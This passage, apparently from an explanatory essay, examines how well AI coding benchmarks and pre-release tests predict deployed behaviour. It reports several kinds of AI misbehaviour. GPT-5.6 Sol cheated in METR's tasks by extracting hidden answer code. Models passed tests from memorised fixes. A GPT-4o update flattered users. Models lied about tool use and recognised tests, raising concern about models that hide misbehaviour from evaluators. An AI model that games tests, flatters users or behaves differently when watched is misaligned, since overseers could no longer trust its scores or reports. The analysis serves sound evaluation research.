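Suppose 60% of the solutions are correct, and the tests reject 20% of the correct ones and accept 30% of the incorrect ones. The score is then $48\%+12\%=60\%$, which equals the true share of correct solutions because the two kinds of error cancel out, even though a fifth of the solutions that passed are wrong. Someone who audits only one kind of error could wrongly conclude that the score is badly biased.

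### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. These were the ones that o3, an OpenAI model, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue did not mention, so correct code with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. For example, the tests for one fix to a mathematics library covered all three issues it solved, but the description mentioned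 only one. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 problems with errors, out of 138 reviewed, make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. This is a minimum, because the auditors did not review the other 362, but it is already higher than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated. The selection also made the audit less likely to find tests that accept incorrect code, because these are more likely to be among the problems that models appear to solve.

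A model can pass a flawed test by remembering the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the name and roughly which software version introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of task descriptions. These tasks were no longer held out, so passing one with a requirement that could not be guessed is better evidence of memory than of skill.

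In the six months before the audit, the best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9%. If the 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve without prior knowledge, a model without such knowledge could score at most 83.6%. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training, and stopped reporting the score.

### Tests that accept incomplete code

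OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so the true share may be higher.

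This time the auditors also looked for tests that check too little and so pass incomplete fixes, which inflates scores. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the review by agents put it at 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews.

The published figures show that a model can pass tasks classed as broken. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks and fails 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents' review identified as broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers identified. In some cases the tests may have accepted incomplete code, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the description omitted.

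The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A copied fix is correct code, so even a better test of the code alone can't distinguish it from a fix the model worked out itself.

### Code that maintainers would merge

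Tests of what code does also leave out other qualities maintainers care about, such as readability and adherence to the project's conventions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

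The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the test scores, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

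Dividing by 68% is correct if the maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accept some bad ones, the models' true rates are lower than the adjusted figures.

Some rejected changes did not fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had accepted wrong answers. Others worked but were badly written. The tests were not designed to judge style, so accepting these changes was not a test error, but it means the score doesn't measure the share of issues a model could resolve for a real project.

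METR also checked for the opposite mistake, tests rejecting acceptable code. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found this mistake in only one issue. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because the two groups asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers looked at problems that a model kept failing and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether particular failed changes were good enough to merge. Code that fails an overly strict test may still be wrong. One issue in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

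The models had one attempt each and received no comments, whereas human developers can usually revise a change after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. Newer models may also do better. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. METR's earlier comparison used its own reviewers and covered only 18 tasks and one model. Those tasks were also much larger, with human fixes averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

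### Counting a cheat as a pass

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

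METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
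|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, with 30 honest successes, 20 cheats and 50 failures. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if it counts as success, and 37.5% if the engineers discard the 20 cheating attempts. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, but the tasks that provoke cheating may well be the hardest. In METR's data, discarding cheating attempts left no results for several of the most informative long tasks.

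The differences become much larger when METR converts success rates into hours. If a model's success rate falls by five points each time the tasks double in length, adding 20 points to that rate increases the task length at which it succeeds half the time by four doublings, or 16 times. The estimate of over 270 hours is also far longer than any task in the suite, where tasks take people a day at most.

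Anyone with only the record of passes and failures would have computed the highest figure, and could not have told how much of it came from cheating. In METR's lower figures, any cheats that it failed to detect still count as successes.

How to score a cheat depends on what the score is for. If people want to know how often the model does the task as they meant it, a cheat is a failure. But a cheat doesn't show that the model would have failed without cheating, so the 11.3-hour estimate may understate its ability. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of competing models. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

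### An update that users liked

People often can't agree on a correct answer in conversation the way they can with code, so developers rely more on users' reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

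OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it released a sycophantic update to its model. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but did not identify the problem as sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

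The fault was in how the trial measured answers. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but people can like an answer because it agrees with them. The update had also introduced a training reward based on the same kind of rating, so training and the trial shared a systematic error, as the weld model's training and held-out labels do when both come from the same gauge. A difference between test inputs and real inputs is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the trial used conversations with real users. A larger trial would probably have produced the same result with less statistical uncertainty. The experts' impressions were less precise, but they didn't depend on whether a user felt flattered.

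OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and the company reports no experiment that separates their effects. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would be willing to block a release on experts' judgement, even when the numbers looked good.

### Forecasts compared with real traffic

A developer can check whether its tests predict real behaviour by making the same measurement before and after a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) did this for several OpenAI models. The researchers took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another language model then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds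 of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After the new model's release, the researchers used the same grading model on real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

Much of the forecast was accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases examined where a real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

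The correlation makes the method look better than it is, since some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A simpler forecast is that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. It was more useful where rates really changed, giving the smaller error in 8 of 11 such cases.

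The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product's software and tools, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Changes in what users asked for seem to have mattered less.

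The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they included a change to the method made after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. Because the same grader counted misbehaviour before and after release, the comparison tests whether the simulated conversations were representative, but not whether the grader was right. If the grader consistently overlooks some kind of deception, both rates will be too low and can still agree. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

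Evaluators outside OpenAI don't have its private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 were wrong by a factor of roughly three or less on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. However, the errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour involving tool use and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat. The age of the conversations affected the forecasts most where people's use of the models had changed most.

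### When a model can recognise a test

A test result reflects a model's behaviour in real use only if the model treats test inputs as it would treat real ones. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its behaviour came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of records from real conversations.

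To see why this matters, suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of test inputs as tests. It misbehaves at rate $m_{\text{test}}$ when it recognises a test and at rate $m_{\text{use}}$ otherwise. The test will measure

$$q\,m_{\text{test}}+(1-q)\,m_{\text{use}}.$$

If the model recognises 99% of the tests and never misbehaves on those, but misbehaves in 2% of other cases, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.02%, a hundredth of the rate in use.

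A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in one. For instance, the tint from a new lamp might not change the weld model's output. GPT-5.2's answers show that it could tell tests from real use, but not that this changed its behaviour. However, Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned models show that a network can learn to misbehave only when a particular cue is present. Building tests from real conversations reduces the problem, since GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones.

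A good result is also harder to interpret when the model recognises that it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about how its testers had set up the evaluation. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating and concealment were open enough for people to notice. If a later model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Checking whether the model had done so or had really improved would require access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers rarely have.

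### What the published comparisons leave out

If a developer's internal tests show that a new model often exceeds the scope its users have authorised, the developer may well be right not to release it. Such tests are meant to inform these decisions.

If a developer withholds a model because it overstepped its authority in a test, nobody will learn how often it would have done so in public use. Comparisons between tests and real use can include only released systems, so they leave out the cases where a test may have been most useful.

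Other gaps arise because developers have a reason to explain a release that publicly went wrong, but rarely write about one that went as their tests predicted. OpenAI itself wrote the account of the GPT-4o update, both SWE-bench audits and the study of its own traffic. METR's evaluation was independent but required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. These cases are too few and too selectively published to calculate how often held-out scores mislead developers. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts with each release and later report the real rates, which would also record the successful predictions.
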